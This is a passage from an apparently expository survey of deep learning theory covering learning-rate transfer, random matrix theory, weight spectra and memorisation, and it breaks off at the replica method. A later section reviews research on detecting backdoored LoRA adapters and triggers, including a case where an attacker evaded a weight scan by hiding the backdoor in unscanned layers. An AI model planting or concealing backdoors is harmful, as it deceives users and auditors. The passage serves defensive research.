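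The rule is different for a language model's embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Only one token enters at each position, so the number of terms in the sum does not grow with the width, and the learning rate should not fall as the width increases. Under the standard parameterisation, all layers share one learning rate, so developers who lower it to keep the hidden layers of a wide model stable also slow down the embedding layer's training unnecessarily.

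Depth also affects how a network should be scaled. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. If 100 layers contribute in unrelated directions, the total grows about tenfold, and multiplying each contribution by $1/\sqrt{100}$ compensates. If the contributions line up, the right factor is $1/100$. Simon and colleagues report that these two rules lead realistic transformers to qualitatively different solutions, and that nobody yet knows which limit is more important to study.

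### Transferring a learning rate

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the practical problem of finding the best settings for a large model that a developer cannot afford to train many times. The developer can search for settings on a small model, but needs a rule for converting them to the large one.

The wide two-weight network shows how μP provides such a rule. Gradient descent diverges when the learning rate times the largest curvature of the loss exceeds 2. In a standard set-up, the incoming weights have size 1, the outgoing weights have size $1/\sqrt m$ and both share a learning rate. The curvature is then about $m$, so the highest stable rate is about 0.02 at width 100 and 0.0002 at width 10,000, and a good setting for the small network would make the large one diverge. With the $1/m$ factor and a learning rate of $\eta_0 m$, the curvature relevant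 to $\eta_0$ ends near 2.8 at both widths. The highest stable value of $\eta_0$ is therefore about 0.7 for both, and a developer can find it using the small network alone.

Yang and co-workers tested this on transformers in 2022 and named the method μTransfer. Simon and colleagues reproduce one of the tests, in which transformers of several widths were trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as the models widened under the standard parameterisation but stayed nearly constant under μP.

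Later researchers have transferred more settings across more kinds of change. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) gives each type of component in a transformer its own learning rate, weight decay, starting scale and Adam settings. There are too many combinations to search at full size, so the search used a model with 50 million parameters and 1.6 billion tokens of text. The benefit carried over to a model with a billion parameters. The compute needed for a training run is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the model, 400 trials on the small model take about as much compute as one run on the larger model.

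Developers have also tried transferring training settings across dimensions other than width. *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025) derives a version of μP for a type of network with a different size parameter, the number of frequencies it represents. *DistP* (2026) covers training in which several copies of a model learn separately for a while before combining their results. In its tests on transformers of width 256, a learning rate of 0.016 stayed close to the best value as depth rose from 4 to 64 layers.

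Developers also train larger models on more text, and *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) points out that μP was not designed for that change. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites other recent research finding that the benefit of μTransfer appears mainly early in training and lasts only if the weight decay is adjusted.

Weight decay with coefficient $\lambda$ shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so the influence of earlier updates fades over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. With $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.1$, this takes 10,000 steps. In a model ten times wider, μP lowers $\eta$ to 0.0001, so it takes 100,000 steps. The difference hardly matters early in training, when little has faded in either model, but later the two models train differently unless the developer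 also raises $\lambda$ tenfold.

### Why the limit does not fully explain the success

The mean-field argument implies that the best learning rate approaches a fixed value as the width goes to infinity. Developers need a stronger result to transfer settings from small models, which are far from infinitely wide. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) describes a further condition, taken from other recent work, that the best setting must converge quickly compared with the model's performance.

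Suppose that a model of width $m$ has a loss $A/m$ above that of an infinitely wide model, and that its best learning rate differs from the limiting value by $B/m^p$. If the loss near the best rate is quadratic with coefficient $c$, copying the small model's rate to a very wide model adds $cB^2/m^{2p}$ to the wide model's loss. Let $A$ and $cB^2$ both equal 1, and let the small model have width 100. If $p=\tfrac12$, the added loss is 0.01, which cancels the entire gain from making the model wide. If $p=1$, it is 0.0001. The best learning rate converges in both cases, but only with $p=1$ is the added loss small compared with the gain from width.

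We can't tell which case applies just from the existence of a limit. Soufiane Hayou has proved that the best learning rate converges under μP for deep linear networks trained on all their data at once, and later work establishes fast transfer in some simpler linear problems. For real transformers, the evidence comes from measurement. Lorenzo Noci and co-workers found that under μP the sharpness of the loss, its largest curvature, changes during training in almost the same way at different widths. Since sharpness limits the learning rate, this would explain why the best rate stays the same across widths, as it does in the two-weight example. It would not explain why the sharpness converges so quickly as width grows, when most other properties of the network are still changing.

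*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) finds that learning rates transfer well under μP even where μP's assumptions do not hold. It also highlights the embedding layer, whose learning rate is much higher under μP than under the standard parameterisation. An embedding layer that learns too slowly can hold back the whole model. If raising this one layer's learning rate provides most of μP's benefit, then successful transfer is weaker evidence for the mean-field picture than it appears, because many other theories would also imply that the embedding layer should learn faster.

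Much of this research assumes that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, in the way that a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. A finer grid takes more computation and gives a more accurate answer. Likewise, if the hypothesis is right, finite width and depth save computation and usually make the result worse. Simon and colleagues say that nobody has made the hypothesis precise or proved it, but that it would be refuted by a benefit of finite size that no infinite network could obtain in any other way.

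The hypothesis also does not specify which infinite network a real one approximates. If width grows while the training data stay fixed, the network can eventually fit its data perfectly, and this limit does not reproduce the scaling laws that relate a language model's loss to its size. Simon and colleagues think that a theory of these laws, and probably of transfer too, will need limits in which model size and data grow together.

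### Dynamical mean-field theory

In a network with one hidden layer, we can describe each neuron by a short list of weights. In a deep network, a neuron has a weight for each neuron in the layer before it, so the list becomes infinitely long. Dynamical mean-field theory, which physicists developed for disordered systems, handles this by replacing the neuron's incoming signals with a single random signal, whose statistics must match those the neurons produce.

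The method starts with a guess about how activations and gradients correlate across inputs and moments of training. The theorist uses the guess to work out how a typical neuron in each layer behaves, calculates new correlations from that behaviour, and repeats the process until the correlations stop changing. Huang and Deng value the method because it covers lazy training, feature learning, and the crossover between them.

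The wide two-weight network can be described by two numbers, the slope $s$ and the average of $a^2+b^2$, whose current values determine how both change. A nonlinear network needs far more numbers. With 1,000 training inputs and 1,000 steps, there are a million input-step pairs, so each table of correlations has $10^{12}$ entries. Theorists therefore use the full method on small problems, and it is far from able to simulate the training of a language model.

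### From settings to behaviour

This theory's contribution to safety so far is to let developers predict how training settings should change with model size. Its scaling rules pass the strictest of the four tests, because developers use them to choose settings for models they have not yet trained. But a good learning rate helps a model learn whatever behaviour its training data reinforce, whether honesty or flattery.

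μP indirectly helps researchers who compare small and large models. If a large model deceives users more often than a small one, the cause might be its size or a badly chosen learning rate for either model. Training both under μP makes the second explanation less likely.

Mean-field theory also implies that a network's answer to any fixed question converges as the width grows, whether or not the answer is true. Sufficiently wide networks trained on the same data should therefore behave alike. If a behaviour keeps changing with width, that would show that the networks are still too narrow for the mean-field limit to apply. This prediction is of little use for commercial models, because their developers increase the data along with the width.

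The choice of limit affects what theory predicts about subliminal learning. Cloud and co-workers' theorem requires teacher and student to share their starting weights. In the mean-field limit only the *distribution* of those weights matters, so a student that starts from a fresh random draw from that distribution should end up the same as one that starts from the teacher's own weights. Any advantage from sharing exact weights therefore has to vanish as the network widens.

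We can calculate how fast it vanishes in a wide version of the three-weight network from the previous section. Each of the $m$ neurons has one incoming weight, one outgoing weight for the trait, and one outgoing weight for each of $q$ harmless outputs. All the weights start random. We train the teacher until its trait slope rises from 0 to 1, then train a student with the same starting weights to match the teacher's harmless outputs. When $q$ is much smaller than $m$, the student's trait slope rises on average by about $0.23\,q/m$. With 10,000 neurons, the rise is about 0.00002 for one harmless output, which is negligible, and about 0.02 for 1,000.

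This calculation is for a toy network, but researchers could check it by repeating the digit experiment at several widths and with different numbers of extra outputs. It also shows why taking only the width to infinity could be misleading about language models. Language models have an output for every token in their vocabulary, and there are usually more tokens than neurons in a layer's output. Letting only the width grow would lead a theorist to conclude that this kind of transfer disappears, even though the ratio that controls it in the toy network is not small in a real model.

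## Random matrix theory: double descent, initialisation and the spectra of trained weights

A limit in which only a network's width grows can hide effects that depend on a ratio, such as the number of outputs per neuron in the subliminal learning example. Random matrix theory handles limits in which two sizes grow together at a fixed ratio. It describes the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries, and researchers have applied it to training data, initial weights and trained weights.

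### Noise with sharp edges

The statistician John Wishart studied random covariance matrices in 1928. In the 1950s the physicist Eugene Wigner modelled the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei as eigenvalues of large random symmetric matrices. Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur found the limiting eigenvalue distribution of large random covariance matrices in 1967.

Suppose we have $n$ samples, each a list of $d$ independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The true variance is 1 in every direction, so the eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix all equal 1. The eigenvalues of the matrix we compute from the samples spread out, because among so many directions some happen to vary too much in the sample and others too little. If $n$ and $d$ grow with a fixed ratio $\gamma = d/n$ of at most 1, the eigenvalues fill the interval between

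$$\lambda_- = (1-\sqrt\gamma)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_+ = (1+\sqrt\gamma)^2,$$

with density $\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}/(2\pi\gamma\lambda)$. This is the Marchenko–Pastur law, and the interval is the bulk. With 400 samples of 100 numbers, $\gamma=0.25$ and the bulk runs from 0.25 to 2.25. Data with no structure at all therefore contain directions with more than twice the true variance.

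Now give one direction a variance of $1+\theta$. Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché showed in 2005, for complex-valued data, that such a direction affects the largest eigenvalue only above a threshold. The same threshold holds for real data. If $\theta > \sqrt\gamma$, an outlier appears near

$$(1+\theta)\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{\theta}\right).$$

In the example the threshold is 0.5, and $\theta=1$ gives an outlier at 2.5, just outside the bulk. Its eigenvector is roughly aligned with the planted direction, with a squared cosine of 0.6. With $\theta=0.4$, the largest eigenvalue stays near 2.25, as it would in pure noise, and its eigenvector is almost unrelated to the planted direction. We would need more than 625 samples to see this weaker pattern.

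### The peak in test error

Linear regression shows how the bulk affects predictions. Let each label be $\beta\cdot x$ plus noise of variance 1, where $x$ has $p$ independent features of variance 1 and $\beta$ has length 1. Let $\gamma = p/n$ be the number of parameters per training example. The excess error is the expected squared error on a new input minus the noise variance, which no method can eliminate.

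With fewer parameters than examples, least squares has one solution. Its error along an eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix has variance $1/(n\lambda_i)$, so directions with small eigenvalues amplify the noise. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law the average of $1/\lambda$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$, and adding up the $p$ directions gives

$$\text{excess error} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \qquad (\gamma<1).$$

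With more parameters than examples, infinitely many solutions fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero finds the shortest one, because every step is a combination of training inputs. The $n$ inputs span only part of the $p$-dimensional space, so on average this solution misses a share $1-1/\gamma$ of the signal, while the noise contributes $1/(\gamma-1)$:

$$\text{excess error} = 1-\frac1\gamma+\frac{1}{\gamma-1} \qquad (\gamma>1).$$

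Trevor Hastie and co-workers worked out this theory in 2019. The last column of the table shows what happens if we add the best possible ridge penalty:

| Parameters per example | Excess error, shortest solution | Excess error, best ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.59 |
| 1.1 | 10.1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

The error rises without limit as the numbers of parameters and examples approach equality, where the lower edge of the bulk reaches zero, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and co-workers named this pattern double descent, though physicists had calculated similar peaks about thirty years earlier. More data can increase the error. With 1,000 parameters, going from 500 examples to 909 raises the excess error from 1.5 to 10.1. The ridge column has no peak, so the peak comes from fitting noise without regularisation, not from the parameter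 count alone.

Even in the second descent, where $\gamma$ exceeds 1, the shortest solution never does better than a model that always answers zero, which has an excess error of 1. Extra parameters help only if they add new information. Suppose the answer depends equally on 200 features, there is no noise, and we have 100 examples. A model given 50 of the features has an error of 1.5, because the 150 missing ones act as noise. A model given all 200 fits the data perfectly and has an error of 0.5.

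This makes the experiment of Zhang and colleagues less puzzling. Their small Inception network had about 33 parameters per training image, and a perfect fit that far beyond the peak need not lead to a large test error. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran and co-workers found peaks in the test error of real networks, near the size at which a network can just fit its training set. The peaks were clearest when some labels were wrong.

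These formulas assume fixed features, but a trained network learns its features from the same examples it then fits. The features are therefore not the independent inputs that the Marchenko–Pastur law requires, and $p/n$ no longer has a clear meaning. In the linear model, the minimum-norm solution outputs zero for any input orthogonal to every training input, but nobody has a comparable formula for how a chatbot responds to unfamiliar inputs.

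Theorists have relaxed some of these assumptions. In a random-features model, which Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht proposed in 2007 to speed up kernel methods, the first layer keeps its random weights and only the second layer is trained. Song Mei and Andrea Montanari calculated the model's test error in 2019, in the limit where the input dimension, the number of neurons and the number of examples grow in proportion. In this limit, each nonlinear neuron behaves like a linear one plus independent noise. When the training labels contain little noise, the test error is lowest if the model is heavily overparameterised, with many more neurons than examples.

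The same methods give a simple account of the scaling laws for a language model's loss. If $n$ examples are enough to learn the $n$ strongest patterns, and the remaining patterns contain a share $n^{-0.5}$ of the signal, then the error is proportional to $n^{-0.5}$. Halving the error then takes four times as much data. Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully analysed a random-features model of this kind in 2022 and obtained power laws in both data and model size. The exponent follows directly from the assumed spectrum of the data, and the features are again fixed. Simon and colleagues still list predicting scaling laws among the open directions for the field.

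### Starting weights for very deep networks

A signal that passes through hundreds of random layers can easily die out or blow up. Let the weights in each layer have variance $v_w$ divided by the number of inputs, and let the added constants have variance $v_b$. In a wide network, the inputs to the neurons in layer $\ell$ are roughly Gaussian with variance $q_\ell$, and

$$q_{\ell+1} = v_w\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma(\sqrt{q_\ell}\,z)^2\big]+v_b,$$

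where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function and $z$ is a standard Gaussian number. A ReLU neuron discards half the signal on average, so without added constants $q_{\ell+1}=v_wq_\ell/2$. Choosing $v_w=2$ keeps the variance constant. With $v_w=1$, fifty layers shrink it by a factor of $10^{15}$, and with $v_w=3$ they multiply it by more than 600 million.

Gradients travel backwards through the same layers. In each one, their variance changes by the factor

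$$c = v_w\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(\sqrt{q_\ell}\,z)^2\big].$$

Over 100 layers, $c=0.9$ reduces the variance of the gradient to 0.003% of its original value, and $c=1.1$ multiplies it by about 14,000. The factor $c$ also controls how the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs changes from layer to layer. When $c$ is below 1, different inputs converge as they pass through the network, and when it is above 1, tiny differences grow until similar inputs no longer have similar representations. Samuel Schoenholz and co-workers found that very deep networks can train at the boundary $c=1$.

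This boundary controls only an average, and random matrix theory gives the rest of the distribution. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input, is a product of one random matrix per layer. For a purely linear network with square Gaussian matrices, the mean squared singular value is 1 at the boundary, but over $L$ layers the largest approaches

$$\frac{(L+1)^{L+1}}{L^L}.$$

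This is 4 with one layer, which is the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur bulk for $\gamma=1$, and about 273 with 100 layers. Since the mean is still 1, most of the other values must be tiny, so the network stretches a few directions greatly and shrinks most of the others almost to zero.

The remedy is dynamical isometry, keeping *all* the singular values close to 1. Orthogonal matrices do this exactly in a linear network, because each one rotates or reflects a signal without changing its length, and so does their product. In 2017, Jeffrey Pennington and co-workers extended the analysis to nonlinear networks and found that tanh networks with orthogonal weights can come close to isometry but ReLU networks cannot, because each layer switches off about half of its neurons.

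Lechao Xiao and co-workers tested this in 2018 by training convolutional networks with up to 10,000 layers on small images. The networks used tanh neurons and had no normalisation layers or shortcut connections, the usual aids for training deep networks. Each filter started with a random orthogonal matrix at its centre and zeros everywhere else, with variances set to the boundary value. Engineers had considered networks of this design untrainable at a small fraction of that depth. The calculation determined the starting weights, so this counts as control by the tests in the opening section.

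Language models still use the shortcuts and the normalisation, which address the same problem in a different way. The theory also describes the network only before training, so a developer can use it to tell whether a deep network will learn, but not what it will learn.

### Power laws in trained weights

*SETOL* (2025) notes that the weights are independent random numbers at the start of training, so the Marchenko–Pastur law applies to each layer. For a layer with an $N\times M$ weight matrix $W$, we can compare the eigenvalues of $W^\top W/N$ after training with the bulk that random weights would produce, and attribute any eigenvalues outside that bulk to training.

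Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney did this for many published networks. In well-trained ones, the density of large eigenvalues fell off roughly as a power law, $\lambda^{-\alpha}$, with no clean separation between a bulk and a few outliers. If $\alpha=2$, there are a tenth as many eigenvalues above 100 as above 10, and if $\alpha=4$, a thousandth as many. A smaller $\alpha$ therefore means a heavier tail, which Martin and Mahoney take as a sign of stronger correlations in the weights. They call their theory heavy-tailed self-regularisation and built it into a tool, WeightWatcher.

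Their most striking claim, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) summarises it, is that $\alpha$ can predict trends in test accuracy across hundreds of pretrained models without training or test data. If so, an outside auditor could assess a model from its weights alone. According to the same summary, later theoretical work places the best value of $\alpha$ near 2.

Two independent studies give reasons for doubt. Matthias Thamm, Max Staats and Bernd Rosenow examined trained networks in 2022 and found that most singular values still followed the predictions for random matrices, while the largest ones and their singular vectors did not. The distribution of these large values was in general not a power law. Fitting a power law still returns a value of $\alpha$ in that case, but the value does not describe the distribution's shape. Xuran Meng and Jianfeng Yao found in 2023 that heavy tails become more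 likely as the classification problem gets harder, whether from noisy data or from a larger number of classes. A heavy tail could therefore reflect a difficult task as well as a good solution.

Published networks often come in families in which the larger models are more accurate, so any quantity that changes steadily with size will correlate with accuracy within a family. A convincing test would compare models of the same size and architecture that differ in quality for a known reason.

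*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) comes closer to such a test, but its evidence is not independent because Martin is one of the theory's originators. Prakash and Martin kept training three small networks long after the networks had begun to generalise. One was a classifier with 200 neurons per hidden layer, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits for up to ten million steps. In all three networks, test accuracy eventually fell again while training accuracy stayed nearly perfect.

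At every checkpoint, Prakash and Martin shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and looked for eigenvalues well above the Marchenko–Pastur edge. They found almost none during memorisation or successful generalisation, and then a growing number as test accuracy declined. Weight decay reduced both the number of outliers and the drop in accuracy. Rescaling the weights did not make the outliers appear in the earlier phases, so the count measures more than overall weight size.

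Shuffling destroys all correlations between weights and preserves only their individual values, as *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) points out. An outlier that survives shuffling must therefore come from a few abnormally large weights. The outlier threshold implies that in a $200\times200$ layer, a single weight more than about $\sqrt{200}\approx14$ times the typical size is enough. A developer could look for such weights directly, so it would be useful to know how much the eigenvalues add to that check.

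Some outliers also turned out to be harmless. To tell which ones mattered, Prakash and Martin had to run random inputs through the model and measure how its outputs changed. They report similar outliers in some large language models and interpret them as a sign of *potentially* harmful overfitting.

### Memorised text and the curvature of the loss

Huang and Deng describe the usual Hessian spectrum of a trained network as a few large outliers above a broad bulk near zero, with gradient descent moving mainly along the outlier directions. Earlier research had linked sharp curvature to memorised training examples. Memorisation matters for privacy and copyright because a model can reproduce those examples word for word.

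Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found that the link between memorisation and high curvature reverses when we average over many examples. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, each with a curvature of 100 along a direction of its own. Averaged over all 1,000, the curvature along each of these directions is only 0.1. A direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of 1, still averages 1, which is ten times sharper. We would therefore look for memorisation in the flattest directions of the average.

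The full Hessian of a language model is too large to compute. Merullo and colleagues approximated it for each weight matrix by combining two smaller matrices: the covariance of the weight matrix's inputs and the covariance of the gradients at its output. In one layer of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with published training data, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. Singular vectors of the weights, which can be computed without data, also separated the two kinds of text in some layers but did not put them in a consistent order.

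Merullo and colleagues then removed the flat directions from the weights. This suppressed recitation of a chosen set of passages about as well as a recent competing method trained on those passages, and it suppressed far more than that method did of the memorised text that neither method had targeted. The edited model became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, though it could still reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. The flat directions are evidently used for more than recitation, so a developer cannot treat them as merely a store of unwanted text.

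The measure also works better for whole models than for single examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that average curvature indicates well how much an image-generating model has memorised, but is a poor guide to which images it will copy. A privacy audit usually needs to identify those images.

### What fine-tuning leaves in the spectrum

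If harmful fine-tuning left a recognisable spectrum, an auditor could detect it without guessing which questions to ask the model. The natural object to study is the update $\Delta W$, the weight matrix after fine-tuning minus the matrix before. Researchers often summarise it by its rank, or by similar measures that give less weight to directions in which the update is small.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, shows how easily these summaries mislead. One common kind of measure counts the singular values above some small cut-off. Another, the stable rank, divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest of them, so a few strong directions make it small. For a random $m\times n$ matrix, the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur bulk gives a stable rank of about

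$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)^2},$$

a quarter of the maximum for a square matrix. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on different kinds of text and compared the updates with noise:

| Update | Singular values above 1% of the largest | Stable rank as a fraction of the maximum | Share of energy in the top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 97.3% | 0.097 | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia | 97.2% | 0.093 | 4.0% |
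| Python code | 97.5% | 0.094 | 3.8% |
| Wikipedia with words scrambled | 94.1% | 0.042 | 9.0% |
| DPO, real preferences | 96.6% | 0.053 | 5.8% |
| DPO, half the preferences swapped | 96.7% | 0.055 | 5.7% |
| Pure noise | 99.6% | 0.436 | 0.6% |

Fine-tuning looks almost like noise by the first measure and far more concentrated by the second. Both results are correct, because each update has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Energy here means squared size.

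For safety, the comparison between updates matters more. Training the model to follow instructions produced an update with almost the same spectrum as training it on Wikipedia. The spectrum from preference training looked the same whether the preferences were real or half of them were swapped at random, which removes the preference signal. Scrambled text produced the most distinctive spectrum. The difference between two OLMo 2 1B checkpoints with different starting weights had a stable rank close to that of a fine-tuning update (0.077 against 0.080).

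Spectra of the complete weight matrices are even less informative. Altaf added a random update to a model, equal in size to the update from real post-training. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 60% to 5%, but a standard measure of the weights' effective rank barely changed, so an auditor relying on that measure would have missed the damage.

Altaf did not fine-tune on harmful answers, so the experiment does not rule out a spectral sign of harmful training. But if these measures cannot distinguish real preferences from scrambled ones, there is little reason to expect them to distinguish bad medical advice from good medical advice in the same style. There is very little evidence that spectra can detect harmful fine-tuning in general.

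### Searching the weights for backdoors

A backdoor is a more promising target because it is narrow. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare word, and then does what an attacker wants. Anyone can publish a LoRA adapter, the small low-rank addition that this kind of fine-tuning produces, and thousands of people may download it. A defender who cannot guess the trigger learns little from testing the adapter's behaviour.

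The outlier threshold gives some grounds for optimism about detection. If an update to a $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ matrix is pure noise apart from one planted direction, that direction separates from the bulk once it holds more than about 0.1% of the update's squared Frobenius norm. A simple rule such as "if you see this word, write that" might well exceed this threshold.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector based on this idea. They took the updates to four attention matrices from one layer of each adapter and calculated five statistics for each matrix, including the largest singular value, its share of the total and the entropy of the spectrum. They then trained a logistic regression on these 20 numbers to separate 400 clean adapters from 100 with backdoors. It made no mistakes on 50 new clean adapters and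 50 new backdoored ones, and the same procedure worked perfectly in three model families.

In one Llama layer, the backdoor's purpose could sometimes be read from the weights. The attack made the model write "HACKED". When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, tokens related to that word usually ranked near the top of the vocabulary along the strongest direction of the weight update. At 1%, those tokens were almost always missing from the top 20.

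The detector got its perfect score on two types of trigger it had seen during training. It raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would mean hundreds of false alarms in a library of 10,000.

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, tested what happens with unfamiliar attacks. They used a public collection of 13,300 adapters and trained detectors on three kinds of attack before testing them on a fourth. Their own detector calculates spectral statistics for every attention head in every layer. They compared it with PEFTGuard, a neural network that reads the raw weights, and with WSD, their name for the method of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. The scores are the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored adapter as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5:

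| Attack absent from training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | WSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent (an inserted sentence) | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| RIPPLE (poisoned weights) | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Syntactic (a sentence structure) | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| StyleBkd (a writing style) | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |

This comparison may understate how well both rival methods can perform. PEFTGuard's training was limited to 24 hours, enough for almost three passes through the data. Pitzalis and colleagues describe WSD as using five numbers per adapter, whereas the method that scored 100% uses 20. WSD also did little better than chance on several attacks it had seen in training, so its statistics apparently contained little information on this collection.

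Z-PEFT's score on one unseen attack, a backdoor planted in instruction data, fell to 0.635 when the collection was more varied. On adapters made with AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant absent from its training, it scored 0.263, which means it mostly ranked clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. The difference it had learned between the two groups was reversed in the AdaLoRA adapters.

A much simpler measurement can match these methods. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that the overall size of the update alone perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters in one set. Yet size was among the weakest statistics that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried. The statistic that reveals a backdoor therefore seems to depend on how the researchers made their adapters, a serious problem for a defender who doesn't know how an attacker made one.

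None of these detectors relies on the Marchenko–Pastur law. A LoRA update of rank 16 has at most 16 non-zero singular values, so there is no bulk of noise from which an outlier could stand out, and results for the limit of large matrices do not apply. The detectors take from random matrix theory only the practice of examining spectra, and they use logistic regression to make the classification.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the singular *vectors* of the update to monitor a model while it runs. They take the 20 strongest output directions from two matrices in each layer and record how closely the model's internal activity normally aligns with each one. They then flag any input that pushes the alignment outside its usual range. In models that drop their safety training when they read a trigger, the method caught between 93% and 100% of triggered responses in eight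 of nine set-ups, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth it caught 67%. They attribute this to trigger words that were common in the ordinary text, and got a much better result with different words.

They also compared their monitor with two others on five models that had acquired backdoors during preference training. It caught at least 98.7% of the triggered inputs in every model. A baseline that measured only the size of the change in internal activity caught between 11.5% and 97.4%, and BEAT, a method that needs no access to the weights, caught at most 32% when both had a false-alarm rate of 2%. This is stronger evidence than the adapter studies offer, because most of the models came from other researchers and the monitor needed no examples of backdoors. But the monitor requires the original model for comparison, and it raises the alarm only when somebody uses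 the trigger, so the defender may not learn of the backdoor until an attacker uses it.

Finding the trigger itself would be better for an audit before release. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToxScreen*. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and gave the defender the weights but no training data or clean model. No method reliably exposed every backdoor. Three gradient-based search methods never found a trigger, though they did find other strings that made the model misbehave. Trying about 24,000 candidate tokens one by one worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but Hughes and colleagues had put the correct trigger on the list.

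*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a more direct method, a statistic that ranks the whole vocabulary from the weights without running the model. In two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then tested the scan against an attacker who knew about it, a kind of test that Pitzalis and colleagues and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had left for future work. The attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers that the scan covers and filled those layers with other changes, such as random noise of a realistic size. The scan then found none of the 16 triggers, and when the filling was noise, the backdoors still worked every time. In the eight models where the attacker had also trained against the scan, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights, but a defender would have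 to know which place to trust.

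## The replica method and phase transitions in learning

Random matrix theory predicts the error of a linear model when the numbers of parameters and examples grow together, but it is much less useful when each weight can only be 1 or −1, or when a network learns its own features. For these problems theorists use the replica method, which physicists developed in the 1970s to study a kind of disordered magnet. Its solutions often contain phase transitions, at which the typical trained network changes abruptly as the amount of data passes a critical value. Such a change in a deployed model would matter for safety, because tests run before it might be poor evidence of how the model behaves afterwards.

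### Averaging over frozen disorder

A spin glass is a magnet with random interactions, such as copper containing a little manganese. Each manganese atom acts as a small magnet, or spin, which we can simplify to a number $w_i$ equal to 1 or −1. Some pairs of spins prefer to point the same way and others prefer to point in opposite ways, depending on the distance between the atoms. The energy is

$$H(w,J) = -\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}w_iw_j,$$

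where the couplings $J_{ij}$ are random but stay fixed while the spins move.

Fixed random couplings can conflict. With three spins and couplings $J_{12}=J_{23}=1$ and $J_{13}=-1$, no arrangement satisfies every pair, and six of the eight arrangements tie for the lowest energy. If all three couplings were 1, only two arrangements would tie. A large spin glass has an enormous number of arrangements with nearly the lowest energy, separated by arrangements with higher energy.

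At inverse temperature $\beta$, the partition function is $Z(J)=\sum_w e^{-\beta H(w,J)}$, and the free energy is $-\tfrac1\beta\log Z(J)$. In a large sample, the free energy per spin is almost the same for every draw of the couplings $J$, so its average describes a typical sample. Averaging $Z$ before taking the logarithm is easier, but rare draws can dominate the result. Suppose $Z=1$ in 999 of 1,000 samples and $Z=10^6$ in the other. The average of $Z$ is about 1,001, and its logarithm is 6.9. The average of $\log Z$ is 0.014, which is much closer to the typical value of zero.

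As we saw in the opening section, the posterior has the form of a Gibbs distribution. Watanabe gives the full correspondence, including the random couplings:

| Spin glass | Learning |
|---|---|
| Random couplings $J$ | Training data |
| Spins | Weights |
| Energy | Total loss (minus the log-likelihood) |
| Equilibrium state | Posterior |
| Partition function | Marginal likelihood |
| Free energy | Free energy |

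A method for averaging the free energy over couplings can therefore also be used to average it over datasets. Derivatives of the averaged free energy give measurable quantities. In a magnet, for example, the derivative with respect to an external field gives the magnetisation.

A physicist can model the disorder by assuming Gaussian couplings and compare the result with experiment, but in learning the disorder comes from data whose source is unknown. Theorists usually avoid this problem with a teacher–student model, in which a "teacher" network with random weights labels random inputs and a "student" network learns from the labelled examples. The replica method also needs a limit in which the system becomes infinitely large, and Watanabe warns that layered networks may not have one, because their parts are not interchangeable.

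### The replica trick

The trick starts from an identity that holds under mild conditions:

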